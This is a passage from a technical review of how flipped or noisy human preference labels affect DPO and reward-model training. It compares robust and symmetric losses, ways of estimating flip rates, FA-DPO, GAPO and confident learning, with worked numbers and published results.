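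The theory excludes this problem by assumption. Natarajan and colleagues state their result for bounded losses, and Chowdhury and colleagues limit the size of the parameters. In practice, stopping training early can have the same effect. Chowdhury and colleagues' main experiment ran for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs on a training set of 10,000, or 1.6 passes through the data. It therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a model has time to memorise its labels.

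The training updates show the same thing from another side. Each loss gives a label a weight that depends on the model's current margin for the labelled winner. These are the weights at ε = 0.2:

| Model's margin for the labelled winner | DPO | Conservative DPO | rDPO | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 0.01 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
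| +3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

rDPO gives more weight than DPO does to labels that the model strongly contradicts, even though these are reasonable to suspect of being flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO's updates on flipped labels push harder in the wrong direction. The method works because its updates on correct labels are also stronger. For example, if 20% of labels are flipped and the model already ranks clear pairs correctly by a margin of 3, the correct labels push the margin up with a weight of 0.38 and the flipped ones push it down with a weight of 1.29. The average push is 0.05 upwards, the same as DPO would give on clean labels. On the noisy labels, DPO gives an average push of 0.15 downwards.

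The forward correction, by contrast, gives almost no weight to a label at a margin of −6, because at an assumed flip rate of 20%, a flip can account for it. Chowdhury and colleagues set the forward loss aside as biased and don't include it in their experiments, although the bias affects its values and not where its minimum lies. With one label per pair, it looks like the safer choice, since the loss never falls below −log(1 − ε). But it is not convex, and a model that starts out confidently wrong will barely learn from the labels that could correct it.

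### What the error bound covers

Chowdhury and colleagues also prove how quickly rDPO learns. With n labels, the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones is at most of order

√(d/n) / (1 − 2ε),

where d is here the number of parameters, not a margin. Setting ε to zero gives a bound for ordinary DPO on clean labels. To reach the same bound, rDPO therefore needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO would need without flips: 1.6 times at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

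These figures come from comparing two upper limits, and the actual increase in the number of labels needed can be larger. For the pair with a 90% preference and 20% flips, estimating the margin to a given precision takes about 5.9 times as many labels as it would without flips. This is because the recorded share of 74% has a larger sampling error than a share of 90% would, and the correction magnifies that error.

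The bound rests on a long list of assumptions:

- The intended labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- Flips are independent and equally likely on every pair, so the bound does not cover flips that depend on the responses.
- The developer knows ε, and it is below one half.
- The parameters are bounded.
- The model is log-linear, meaning that training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features.
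- The starting model's responses vary along every direction in the space of features, so that the data carry information about every parameter.

Log-linearity is the hardest of these assumptions to accept. Chowdhury and colleagues give a version of the bound for neural networks, but it contains an extra term that does not shrink as n grows, so the theory doesn't show that the error goes to zero for the language models people train.

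Their experiments are more encouraging. In one, a small language model learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, rDPO's reviews had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. DPO on the noisy labels scored 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. When they trained a separate reward model first, the conservative loss did help, raising the average reward from 0.78 with no correction to 0.87, but the unbiased loss raised it further, to 0.94.

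In that experiment they knew ε because they had flipped the labels themselves. For the helpful-harmless dataset they tried four values from 0.1 to 0.4, chose 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on part of the test set, and used the same value for conservative DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, rDPO improved on the starting model's win rate by 51.2%, DPO by 45.8% and conservative DPO by 39.2%. Conservative DPO might have done better with an ε chosen for it.

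Accuracy depends only on the signs of the margins, and with enough data those signs are the same whatever ε the developer assumes. The differences in accuracy between the four values must come from limited data and training time, so the value of 0.1 is not an estimate of the dataset's flip rate.

### Accuracy holds up better than win rates

If flips don't change any signs, a reward model should still perform well when many labels are flipped. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested this by flipping labels in four public datasets and training reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance was unaffected until 30 to 40% of labels were flipped.

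"Unaffected" is too strong. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, with the lowest figure coming from a 7-billion-parameter model on the helpful-harmless data. These percentages also make the result look better than it is, because guessing already scores 50%. If the 7-billion-parameter model's peak was 72%, the accuracy Yeh and colleagues' DPO model reached on the same dataset, its accuracy with 30% of labels flipped would be about 57%.

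The pattern in the predictions does match the theory. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50% but did not reverse. With 30% of labels flipped at random, no response can have a recorded preference probability above 70%, so a well-fitted model has to become less confident.

Gao and colleagues found large losses only at high noise rates, though their abstract seems to contradict the conclusion above. Below 30% noise, 10 percentage points more noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Losses of 20 to 30 points appeared only above 40% noise, and at 45% the trained model still beat the starting model more than half the time. In the abstract, they warn that 10 percentage points more noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, which describes only the worst part of the range. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes another noise-robust training method,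 repeats that figure as a reason for concern.

In both experiments, the damage is moderate at first and becomes severe somewhere past a flip rate of 30 or 40%. The theory also predicts this, because the remaining signal is proportional to 1 − 2ε. Raising the flip rate from 40% to 45% therefore halves the signal and quadruples the number of labels needed.

Much of the remaining difference comes from what each group measured. Shen and colleagues checked whether reward models ranked existing pairs correctly, and a pair whose margin shrinks from 2 to 0.1 still counts as correct. Gao and colleagues trained a language model with DPO, then used a reward model to compare its new responses with the starting model's. This comparison depends on margin size, because small margins keep the trained model close to the starting one. Before flipping, Gao and colleagues' labels always favoured the response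 with the higher reward, so DPO's margins would settle at about log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 0.85 at 30% flips, 0.41 at 40% and 0.20 at 45%.

Another difference is that Gao and colleagues added noise to clean labels, while Shen and colleagues started with human labels that already contained an unknown number of flips and added more. If a fifth of the labels in a dataset are already flipped, reversing a random 30% of all the labels brings the flipped share to 38%.

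The sign result can fail when a model is too simple to represent the right ranking, a case neither experiment tested. Such a model can fit some pairs only at the expense of others, and flips can change which trade-off fits the data best. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* cites earlier work showing that for simple models, typically linear ones, even mild random noise can produce results close to guessing.

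Gao and colleagues also tried simpler remedies than a corrected loss. A heavier penalty for moving away from the starting model did not generally help, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) made things worse. They then removed close pairs, as measured by the true reward model. This helped when the noise came from Bradley-Terry chance, which mostly affects close pairs. It did not help against random flips, which are equally common among close and clear pairs, so removing close pairs left the share of flipped labels unchanged.

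### Why ordinary preference data do not reveal ε

Outside simulations, developers have to choose a value for ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. For the helpful-harmless dataset, the available evidence fits both ends of that range. If labels favour A 74% of the time, rDPO gives a margin of 1.19 with ε = 0.05 but 2.20 with ε = 0.2.

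If the reward function can take any form, ε is not identifiable from the labels. The trade-off between ε and the margin on a single pair applies to the whole dataset, because a lower flip rate with correspondingly smaller margins gives the same predictions for every pair. With only one label per pair, even the 74% has to be estimated by pooling similar pairs.

Shen and colleagues' results illustrate the ambiguity. As they added flips, predictions collapsed towards 50% faster for the helpful-harmless data than for some other datasets, and they suggest its labels may have been noisier from the start. But they also found that its paired responses are much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, one of the other datasets. More similar responses probably have smaller true margins, which would produce the same collapse without any flips.

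Estimating ε requires some extra information, and the literature offers three kinds.

### Pairs that everyone judges alike

If every annotator would intend the same answer on a pair, any opposing label is a flip. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* bases its estimator on such "perfect examples". It proves that if each category has at least one, and the model learns the noisy label probabilities accurately, then the model's predictions on those examples give the noise transition matrix. In preference data, the most lopsided pairs serve as the perfect examples. If the recorded preference on those pairs peaks at 85%, the flip rate is 15%.

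The method overestimates ε when no pair is perfectly clear. If the clearest pairs have a true margin of 3 and 5% of labels are flipped, 9.3% of the labels on those pairs favour the worse response, so the estimate is nearly twice the true value. Overfitting makes the method underestimate ε, because a model that has memorised its labels predicts probabilities near 100% even when many labels are flipped. In the paper's experiments, estimating the noise was the main obstacle to near-perfect robustness.

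A more direct approach is to plant pairs with an obvious answer, such as a sensible reply next to a string of random words, and count the wrong labels. If 50 of 1,000 such labels favour the random words, the flip rate on those pairs is 5%. The rate on ordinary pairs may differ, since people probably make more mistakes when comparing long, similar answers.

### Three labels per pair

*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) shows that with C categories, each item needs at least 2C − 1 noisy labels for the data to determine the true labels and the error rates. A choice between two responses therefore needs at least three. *Instant* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a related theorem that three labels are necessary and sufficient if each is informative, which for a single flip rate means that ε is not one half.

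Suppose three annotators independently flip 5%, 10% and 20% of their labels, and every preference pair has one answer that all three intend. For any two annotators, let c be twice their agreement rate minus one. Then c equals (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂), where ε₁ and ε₂ are their flip rates. Two annotators give only one equation for two unknown rates, but adding a third gives three equations for three unknowns. Here the first and second annotators agree on 86% of preference pairs, the first and third on 77%, and the second and third on 74%, so the values of c are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. For the first annotator, (1 − 2ε₁)² = 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, so ε₁ = 5%.

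For preference data, the calculation's weak point is its assumption that all three annotators intend the same answer. If each of them independently intends the better response 90% of the time on every pair, the calculation gives the first annotator an error rate of 14% instead of 5%, because it counts every label that opposes the better response, whether the annotator slipped or honestly chose the other one. More labels from the same kind of annotators don't solve this. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a similar limit for anonymous two-way labels. They determine the average preference on a question, but unless that preference is unanimous, they don't determine two further parameters that describe the disagreement.

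Nguyen and colleagues avoid paying for extra labels by generating them from the labels of similar items. This worked well on image datasets. For preference pairs, it would require similar pairs to have the same correct answer as well as the same recorded preference.

### Three responses to the same prompt

The last kind of information comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which margins add. If A beats B by a margin of 2 and B beats C by 2, then A must beat C by 4. Flips break this rule because they compress wide margins more than narrow ones, and only the right value of ε makes the corrected margins add up again. With 10% flips, for example, the log-odds of the recorded labels are 1.42 for A over B, 1.42 for B over C and 2.05 for A over C, which is less than the 2.83 that the first two add up to.

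The shortfall is easy to detect only when the margins are wide. With these margins, about 150 labels on each of the three pairs are enough to make the shortfall twice its standard error. With margins of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, it takes about 160,000 per pair, because flips shrink small margins by nearly the same factor and the shrunken margins still nearly add up.

A reward model that gives each response a single score imposes this rule automatically, so developers can fit ε along with the rewards. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) estimates a flip rate using the same formula for q. The researchers fit the reward on four fifths of their comparisons, freeze it, and then estimate ε and the overall scale of the margins together on the remaining fifth. They found that using the training comparisons for both steps understates the flip rate, as one would expect if the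 reward had partly fitted the flipped labels.

The approach needs prompts with at least three responses. Chowdhury and colleagues' film reviews had four per prompt, but in the helpful-harmless data workers compared only two at each turn. The approach also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, and annotators with different preferences can violate that model even if none of them mislabels a pair. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reports a proof that mixtures of Bradley-Terry models are not identifiable in general, so different mixtures can produce the same data. For example, if 10% of annotators have exactly the opposite preferences to everyone else, the group's anonymous labels favour A with probability 0.9σ(d) + 0.1σ(−d), which is also the formula for a 10% flip rate.

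## Symmetric losses and flips that depend on the responses

Since ordinary preference data do not reveal the flip rate, a loss that works without it would be useful. Nishimori and colleagues propose one in Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO). They keep DPO's implicit margin z but replace the logistic loss with a symmetric one, meaning that at every margin

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K

for some constant K. The sigmoid loss, ℓ(z) = σ(−z), has this property. It is 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.95 at −3, and the two values always add up to 1. For the logistic loss the sum is 1.39 at a margin of 0 and 3.10 at a margin of 3.

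Let z be the margin for the response that the annotator meant to choose. If a share ε of labels flip at random, the average loss on that pair is

(1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε ℓ(−z) = (1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε (K − ℓ(z)) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(z) + εK.

Over a whole dataset, the noisy loss is therefore the clean loss multiplied by 1 − 2ε, plus a constant. As long as ε is below one half, any reward function with a lower clean loss than another also has a lower noisy loss, even if both make mistakes, so we can compare them without knowing ε. The logistic loss lacks this property, which matters when a model is too simple to represent the right ranking.

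### What a symmetric loss gives up

A convex symmetric loss must be a straight line, because the symmetry condition also makes it concave. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − z, is one example. It has no lower bound, so training can keep lowering it by widening margins. The sigmoid loss and the ramp loss (a sloping line cut off at 0 and 1) are bounded but not convex, so training can get stuck. At a margin of −6, the sigmoid loss gives a label a weight of 0.002, compared with 1.00 for DPO. Like the forward correction, it therefore limits the damage from flipped labels but barely corrects a model that starts out confidently wrong.

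The margins also no longer measure how strong a preference is. If annotators choose A with probability p, the expected sigmoid loss at margin d is p − (2p − 1)σ(d). Whenever p is above one half, this loss keeps falling as d grows, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference both push the margin towards infinity. The expected logistic loss is instead smallest at margins of 0.04 and 4.60, respectively. With SymPO, the size of the margin depends on training choices such as the learning rate and when to stop.

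Nishimori and colleagues prove that a correct ranking is enough for the trained model to have a higher expected reward than the starting model, but not that it improves as much as it would with clean labels. The result also assumes unlimited data, and under that assumption the logistic loss gets the ranking right too. Any advantage over DPO, which uses the logistic loss, must therefore arise when the data or the model is limited.

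Their experiments do show an advantage. In one, they paired images of handwritten digits, used each digit's value as the reward and drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model. They trained a small network on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes, then measured how often it gave the larger digit the higher score.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
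| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

The logistic loss probably did badly because 100 passes gave the network time to memorise flipped labels.

The differences were smaller for language models. Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from the helpful-harmless data, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare its answers with reference responses. Raising the share of random flips from 0 to 40% lowered the win rate from 84.5% to 79.6% with DPO and from 85.8% to 82.1% with the sigmoid loss. On UltraFeedback, the win rate fell from 60.3% to 55.5% with DPO and from 63.3% to 60.7% with the sigmoid loss. Part of the gap between the two losses was there before they added any flips.

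Robust DPO, the unbiased correction, did no better than plain DPO here, even when given the true flip rate. But the appendix shows the second term of the robust DPO loss with the wrong sign, which would make it a constant multiple of the conservative DPO loss. If the code has the same error, the experiment did not test robust DPO.

### When two error rates merge into one

All those flips were uniformly random. Nishimori and colleagues claim more, namely that symmetric losses also work when the two rows of the noise transition matrix have different error rates. Let π be the share of pairs on which the annotator means to choose the first response, ε₁ the flip rate on those pairs, and ε₂ the flip rate on the rest. Swapping the two responses and reversing the label changes no loss that depends on a difference of rewards. If we do this to a random half of the pairs, the two groups mix, and the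 overall flip rate for either label becomes

π ε₁ + (1 − π) ε₂.

In the example, π is 0.8 and the rates are 0 and 0.5, so the merged rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

The formal proof establishes only this average. The noisy loss is a rescaled clean loss only if the flip rate is also the same on every pair, or at least unrelated to the losses on those pairs. After the swapping, the flip rate for a given winner and loser is an average of ε₁ and ε₂, weighted by how often that winner was in the first slot. The weights are the same for every pair only if the winner-loser pairs have the same distribution whichever slot holds the winner. The lemma does not state this condition.

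An annotator's habit of clicking on the left produces the same flip rate on every pair, provided the interface places responses at random. If an annotator who means to choose the right-hand response clicks left 20% of the time, and never errs the other way, the flip rate is 10% on every pair.

Nishimori and colleagues' example does not satisfy this condition. They draw two numbers from a two-dimensional Gaussian and label the larger one as better, and the first number is larger 80% of the time. When the gap is wide, the first number is nearly always larger, so few of those labels are subject to the 50% error rate. The merged flip rate works out to 25% for near-ties, 7.8% when the numbers differ by one standard deviation of their difference, and 1.7% when they differ by two. Their plot shows that random swapping leaves the loss unchanged, which would be true for any labels.

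Without the condition, the ranking guarantee can fail. Suppose that 45% of pairs are about coding, with the winner always first and no flips, and 55% are about cooking, with the winner always second and 40% of labels flipped. A reward function that ranks only the coding pairs correctly misranks 55% of all pairs but contradicts 33% of the recorded labels, while one that ranks only the cooking pairs correctly misranks 45% but contradicts 67%. Choosing the function that contradicts fewer recorded labels therefore selects the one that misranks more pairs.

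### An annotator who always favours GPT-4

Nishimori and colleagues motivate unequal error rates with the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's, regardless of quality. They give this annotator error rates of 0 and 1, but their proof requires both rates to be below one half.

Suppose GPT-4's response is always in the first slot and is better on 70% of pairs, but every label favours it. The labels are the same as if GPT-4's responses were always better, so no loss function can recover the 30% of pairs that GPT-3.5 should have won. The flip rate is 100% on those pairs and zero on the others, so the merged rate is 30%. Shuffling the slots gives both rows of the matrix a 30% error rate but adds no information about the flipped pairs. A bias towards one model's answers is a content-dependent flip, which the merger does not cover.

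A milder bias can satisfy the limit on the rates and still do harm. Suppose 40% of intended choices of GPT-3.5 are recorded as choices of GPT-4, and none are flipped the other way. If annotators intend to choose GPT-4 with probability p, the label is GPT-4 with probability p + 0.4(1 − p), which is above one half whenever p is above one sixth. GPT-3.5's response therefore has to be better by a margin of 1.61 before it gets most of the labels.

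### Flip rates that vary from pair to pair

Content-dependent flips are less harmful when the flip rate depends on the pair but not on which response the annotator meant to choose. For instance, annotators may make more slips on long texts without leaning towards either response. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2018), in *Learning from binary labels with instance-dependent noise*, analyse this case for two-way labels in general. If ρ is the flip rate on a particular pair, the recorded preference q and the intended preference p satisfy

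q − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(p − ½).

If ρ is below one half on every pair, the response that most annotators intend to choose also wins most of the recorded labels. Menon and colleagues prove that if a method's error on noisy labels approaches the best possible, so does its error on clean labels. The gap between the method's error and the best possible can be up to 1/(1 − 2ρ_max) times as large on clean labels as on noisy ones, where ρ_max is the highest flip rate on any pair. This factor is 5 when ρ_max is 40%. They also give a bound based on an average over pairs, under which a few very noisy pairs do limited harm.

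This guarantee covers only which response is better. A developer who wants to keep pairs with an intended preference above 90% would need a recorded-preference cutoff of 0.9 − 0.8ρ, where ρ is the pair's flip rate. That cutoff is 82% when ρ is 10% and 66% when ρ is 30%, so the developer would have to know ρ for each pair.

We can sort pairs by preference strength if we also assume that flips are most common where p is near one half and become rarer as the preference gets stronger, which Menon and colleagues call boundary-consistent noise. The factor 1 − 2ρ then grows with preference strength, so a stronger intended preference always produces a stronger recorded one. If clear pairs have more flips, the order can reverse. For example, a 90% preference with 30% flips is recorded as 66%, while a 75% preference with 5% flips is recorded as 72.5%.

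Slips are plausibly more common when the two responses are similar, and Nishimori and colleagues expect this in real data. But carelessness can also affect easy pairs, and a bias towards one model's answers can be strong even when the responses differ greatly in quality.

Menon and colleagues also prove that an existing algorithm, Isotron, can learn from boundary-consistent noise without knowing the flip rates. Isotron learns the curve that relates scores to label probabilities instead of assuming it is logistic. The proof requires the clean labels to follow a generalised linear model. That would include a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is linear in fixed features, but not a language model whose weights are all trained.

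### The case for ignoring the noise

If most recorded labels on a pair are right, it may be enough to train on the data as they are. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, make a precise argument for doing so. They measure how much of the original signal survives on each item. For two-way labels, this relative signal strength is

(q − ½) / (p − ½),

or zero if the ratio is negative. Uniform flips give 1 − 2ε everywhere. The signal is zero wherever the flips have reversed the majority.

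Let s be the share of items whose signal strength is at or below some level κ. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the error rate of any method trained only on n noisy labels exceeds the best possible rate by at least s/2, plus a term of order 1/(κ√n). The classifier that contradicts the fewest noisy labels exceeds the best possible rate by at most about s, plus a term that also shrinks roughly as 1/(κ√n). No correction can guarantee much better without extra knowledge about the flips.

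They also work out when ignoring the noise leads to the right answer on every item. If the intended labels are unanimous, each intended answer only has to be recorded correctly more often than it is flipped. If the intended labels can be split in any proportion, the flip rate may vary between items, but on each item it has to be the same for both answers and below one half. Preference data need the stricter condition, because people often disagree. The milder GPT-4 bias, for example, leaves the right majority on unanimous pairs but reverses it on some split pairs.

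Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks overfit when trained directly on noisy labels. They instead take features from a network trained without those labels and fit only a linear classifier on top. On a set of photographs with human labels, 40% of them wrong, this reached 95.7% accuracy, slightly below the 96.3% of the best competing method. They estimate that the majority label was wrong for at most 4% of the photographs. The experiments did not include preference pairs, and nobody has a comparable estimate for them. For a reward model, the equivalent would be to freeze the language model and train only the layer that outputs the score. The theory does not cover the size of the margins, which DPO also needs.

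### FA-DPO: a separate flip rate for each pair

Extra knowledge about the flips can beat the worst case. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, try to learn the flip rate of each pair during training. Their method, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), uses the forward correction with a flip rate that varies:

−log[(1 − ε(x)) σ(z) + ε(x) (1 − σ(z))], with ε(x) = σ(ω·h(x) + ω₀).

Here h(x) is a list of features of the pair, and ω and ω₀ are learned weights. The features are the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities, and implicit rewards. Training starts with a warm-up for the flip model, then alternates between updating the language model and the flip model.

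Xu and colleagues prove that this loss has the same minimum as the clean loss if ε(x) is correct. They also prove that gradient descent quickly finds the right weights for the flip model if the language model already predicts the intended preferences correctly. Each result assumes that the other model is already correct, so together they do not show that the alternating procedure will learn both models correctly.

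The flip model's features stay the same when the two responses swap places, so ε(x) cannot depend on which response the annotator meant to choose. FA-DPO can learn that annotators make more mistakes when the responses differ greatly in length, but not that their mistakes favor the longer response.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues built a random logistic model on such features and flipped every pair to which it gave a score above 0.8. The flips were therefore systematic, with a flip rate of 100% in one region and zero elsewhere. With 40% of pairs flipped, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on HH_Golden, a variant of the helpful-harmless data with very clear preferences, gave these results on clean test pairs:

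| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 98.9% | 58.6% |
| Robust DPO | 96.8% | 56.8% |
| FA-DPO | 99.6% | 98.8% |

DPO's 58.6% is about what a model would score if it had learned the recorded labels perfectly, flips included. Zhu and colleagues' bound implies that when 40% of pairs are reversed, no method can guarantee an excess error below 20 percentage points across all such problems. FA-DPO does far better because its assumptions fit this problem. Xu and colleagues made the fit less exact by giving FA-DPO only the length features in these runs, but the flips still came from the family of models that FA-DPO assumes.

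On UltraFeedback with no added flips, where any wrong labels were already in the dataset, FA-DPO was more accurate than DPO (73.1% against 68.2%), but its win rate was no higher (66.9% against 67.0%). These results leave open how well FA-DPO's flip model describes annotators' real mistakes.

### Length as a bias or a preference

Even with a flip model that could represent a lean towards longer responses, we may be unable to distinguish flips from a real preference for length. Suppose two responses are equally good apart from length, and 73% of labels favour the longer one. Perhaps annotators value the extra length, which is worth a margin of 1, and no labels are flipped. Or perhaps their intended choices split evenly, but 46% of those who mean to choose the shorter response record the longer one. The recorded labels then favour the longer response 0.5 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 73% of the time, and 23%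 of all labels are flipped.

The same construction works for every pair. Suppose the recorded label favours the longer response with probability q, and let p be any lower probability that the annotator intended to choose it. If a fraction (q − p)/(1 − p) of the labels intended for the shorter response are flipped, and no others are, then the recorded label favours the longer response with probability q. More labels of the same kind can't show whether annotators intended to choose the longer response that often or flips raised the rate, because both explanations predict the same data. A symmetric loss doesn't help either, and a model trained with it will learn to reward length in both cases.

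Developers can detect a bias towards the left-hand response by showing the same pair in both orders. The effect of length is harder to isolate because length is part of the response. Developers could pad one response with empty phrases and see whether annotators like it more. If they do, length itself influences the choice, but that influence is an error only if the annotators would not stand by it once someone pointed it out.

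### Flipping labels by length

In a simulation, researchers can add a length bias that they know is an error. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, did this by flipping labels in the helpful-harmless data so that shorter responses won more often. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with plain DPO, with Dr. DPO and with their own method, Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO).

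Dr. DPO, which Junkang Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies distributionally robust optimisation to DPO. In practice, it gives less weight to pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels. GAPO shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces a batch's average margin, and gives less weight to pairs whose margins fall sharply. The table shows how often each trained model ranked the test pairs correctly.

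| Labels flipped by length | DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

With random flips, Dr. DPO was more accurate than DPO at every flip rate, with 64.2% against 62.9% at a rate of 20%, and 58.8% against 57.0% at 40%. With length-dependent flips, it was ten points more accurate at a rate of 10% but less accurate than DPO from 20% onwards. A likely reason is that a model can learn a simple rule such as "shorter is better". Dr. DPO then gives less weight to correct labels that favour long responses, because they conflict with the model's predictions, and this strengthens the rule. The size of the gap is uncertain because DPO was less accurate at 10% than at 20%, which suggests considerable variation between runs.

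GAPO's better results do not come from finding the flips. In a separate run with 20% random flips, Cho and colleagues found that 30.1% of labels were flipped in the fifth of pairs to which GAPO gave the least weight, compared with 16.9% in the fifth with the most weight. Flagging the lowest-weighted fifth as flipped would give a detection rate and a precision of about 30%.

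## Confident learning applied to preference pairs

Corrected and symmetric losses keep every pair and limit the damage from flipped labels. Confident learning instead estimates which labels are wrong, so that developers can remove those pairs and train on the rest. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed it for classification in *Confident Learning* and released it as an open-source package, Cleanlab. The method needs only the recorded labels and a model's predicted probabilities, so it works with almost any model, including a reward model.

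### How the method flags a label

Suppose the items are photographs with labels such as "dog" and "fox". The method has five steps:

1. Split the data into several parts (four in most of the paper's experiments). Train a model on all parts but one, predict the labels of the part left out, and repeat until every item has a prediction. These out-of-sample probabilities come from models that never saw the item's own label. A model that had seen a wrong label could have memorised it and would then be confident in it.
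2. Set a threshold for each category. The threshold for "dog" is the average probability of "dog" over all items labelled "dog".
3. Count the items that probably belong to each category. A photograph labelled "fox" counts as a probable dog if its probability of "dog" is at least the dog threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, it counts towards the category with the highest probability. If it reaches none, it doesn't count at all. The table of counts, with recorded labels as rows and probable true labels as columns, is the confident joint.
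4. Scale each row so that it adds up to the actual number of items with that recorded label, then divide by the size of the dataset. This gives an estimated share for every combination of recorded and true label, and from those shares the overall error rate and the noise transition matrix.
5. Flag every item whose probable true label differs from its recorded one.

The thresholds correct for a model being more confident about some classes than others. If a model assigns overly high probabilities to "dog", its average for "dog" is also high, so a photograph needs a higher probability to count as a dog.

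The estimated error rate can be higher than the share of flagged items, because the fourth step assumes that uncounted items are mislabelled at the same rate as counted ones. If 10 of 100 photographs labelled "fox" are probable dogs, 40 are probable foxes and 50 are not counted, the method flags 10% of the photographs but estimates an error rate of 20%.

### When the flags are exactly right

Confident learning assumes that each item has one true category and that the chance of an error depends only on that category. If annotators label 90% of dog photographs "dog" and 10% "fox", a perfect model of the recorded labels gives each of those photographs a probability of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox".

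Northcutt and colleagues call such probabilities ideal, and prove that with them confident learning flags every wrong label and no correct ones. It also recovers the error rates, up to rounding. The proof assumes that items in each category receive the correct label more often than any other label, and that each label is more common among items of its own category than among items of any other category.

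A weaker theorem allows errors in the model's predicted probabilities for every item. Recovery is still exact, again up to rounding, if each predicted probability stays on the same side of its threshold as the ideal one. The theorem assumes that the errors are uniformly distributed over a range whose width depends on the distance between the ideal probability and the threshold. Errors that shift a whole category don't affect recovery, because the threshold shifts with them. This theorem needs only the second condition on the noise, but it also requires that no item reach two thresholds.

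With two equally common categories and 10% of labels flipped in each, the ideal probability of an item's true category is 0.9. The threshold is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, because 90% of the items with a given label truly belong to that category and 10% don't. The model's probability for the true category can therefore fall 0.08 below the ideal before a flipped label goes undetected. Developers can't check this condition on their own data without knowing the true labels.

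### Results on photographs

Northcutt and colleagues tested the flags on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, after changing some of the labels at random. With 20% of labels wrong, the default version detected 86 to 88% of the wrong labels, with a precision of 67 to 70%. At the low end of both ranges, it wrongly flagged about one correct label in ten. With 40% of labels wrong, it detected 84 to 91% of them, with a precision of 77 to 78%.

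These are good results for a task that suits the method, since nearly all of the photographs have one right answer. Human reviewers also checked 500 flagged images from ImageNet, a much larger set with a thousand categories and no deliberately added errors. In 58% of them, the reviewers found a wrong label, several objects in the picture, or overlapping categories. The most common combinations in the confident joint included "projectile" for "missile" and "tub" for "bathtub", where either label is defensible.

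They also applied the method to Amazon reviews, with the star rating as the label. They first removed all two-star and four-star reviews, because these are hard to tell from one-star and five-star reviews and could have inflated the number of apparent errors. Doing the same with preference data would mean removing the hard pairs first, which requires knowing which pairs are hard.

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) compared confident learning's flags with human judgments, using a version of the CIFAR-10 test set in which many people had labelled each photograph. It scored each photograph's uncertainty from 0, when everyone gave the recorded label, to 2, when everyone agreed on a different label. More than 30% of the flagged photographs scored 0. Since everyone had agreed with the recorded labels for these photographs, the flags came from errors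 by the model.

When Zhang and Evans used confident learning to look for CIFAR-10 photographs with a score above 0.5, precision stayed below 25% however many they flagged. Such photographs are rare in CIFAR-10, so flagging at random would have been less precise. Still, confident learning is a poor way to find items that people disagree about, as well as an imperfect way to find mistakes.

### One threshold for pairs

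A preference pair has two possible labels, "first response preferred" and "second response preferred". Since the order is arbitrary, we can list every pair in both orders, keeping the two copies together when we split the data. A reward model's probability for the recorded label, s = σ(margin of the labelled winner), is the same in both orders.

Each pair then appears once with the labelled winner first and once with it second. Both thresholds are averages of s over all pairs, so they are the same number t, the model's average confidence in the recorded labels. The probability of the opposite label is 1 − s, and the method flags a pair when

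1 − s ≥ t.

If t is 0.68, confident learning flags pairs with s of 0.32 or less, or a margin of log(0.32/0.68) = −0.75 or lower. It counts a label as correct if the margin is at least +0.75, and does not count pairs in between. The estimated error rate is the number of flagged pairs divided by the total number of pairs flagged or counted as correct. No pair can reach both thresholds as long as t is above one half.

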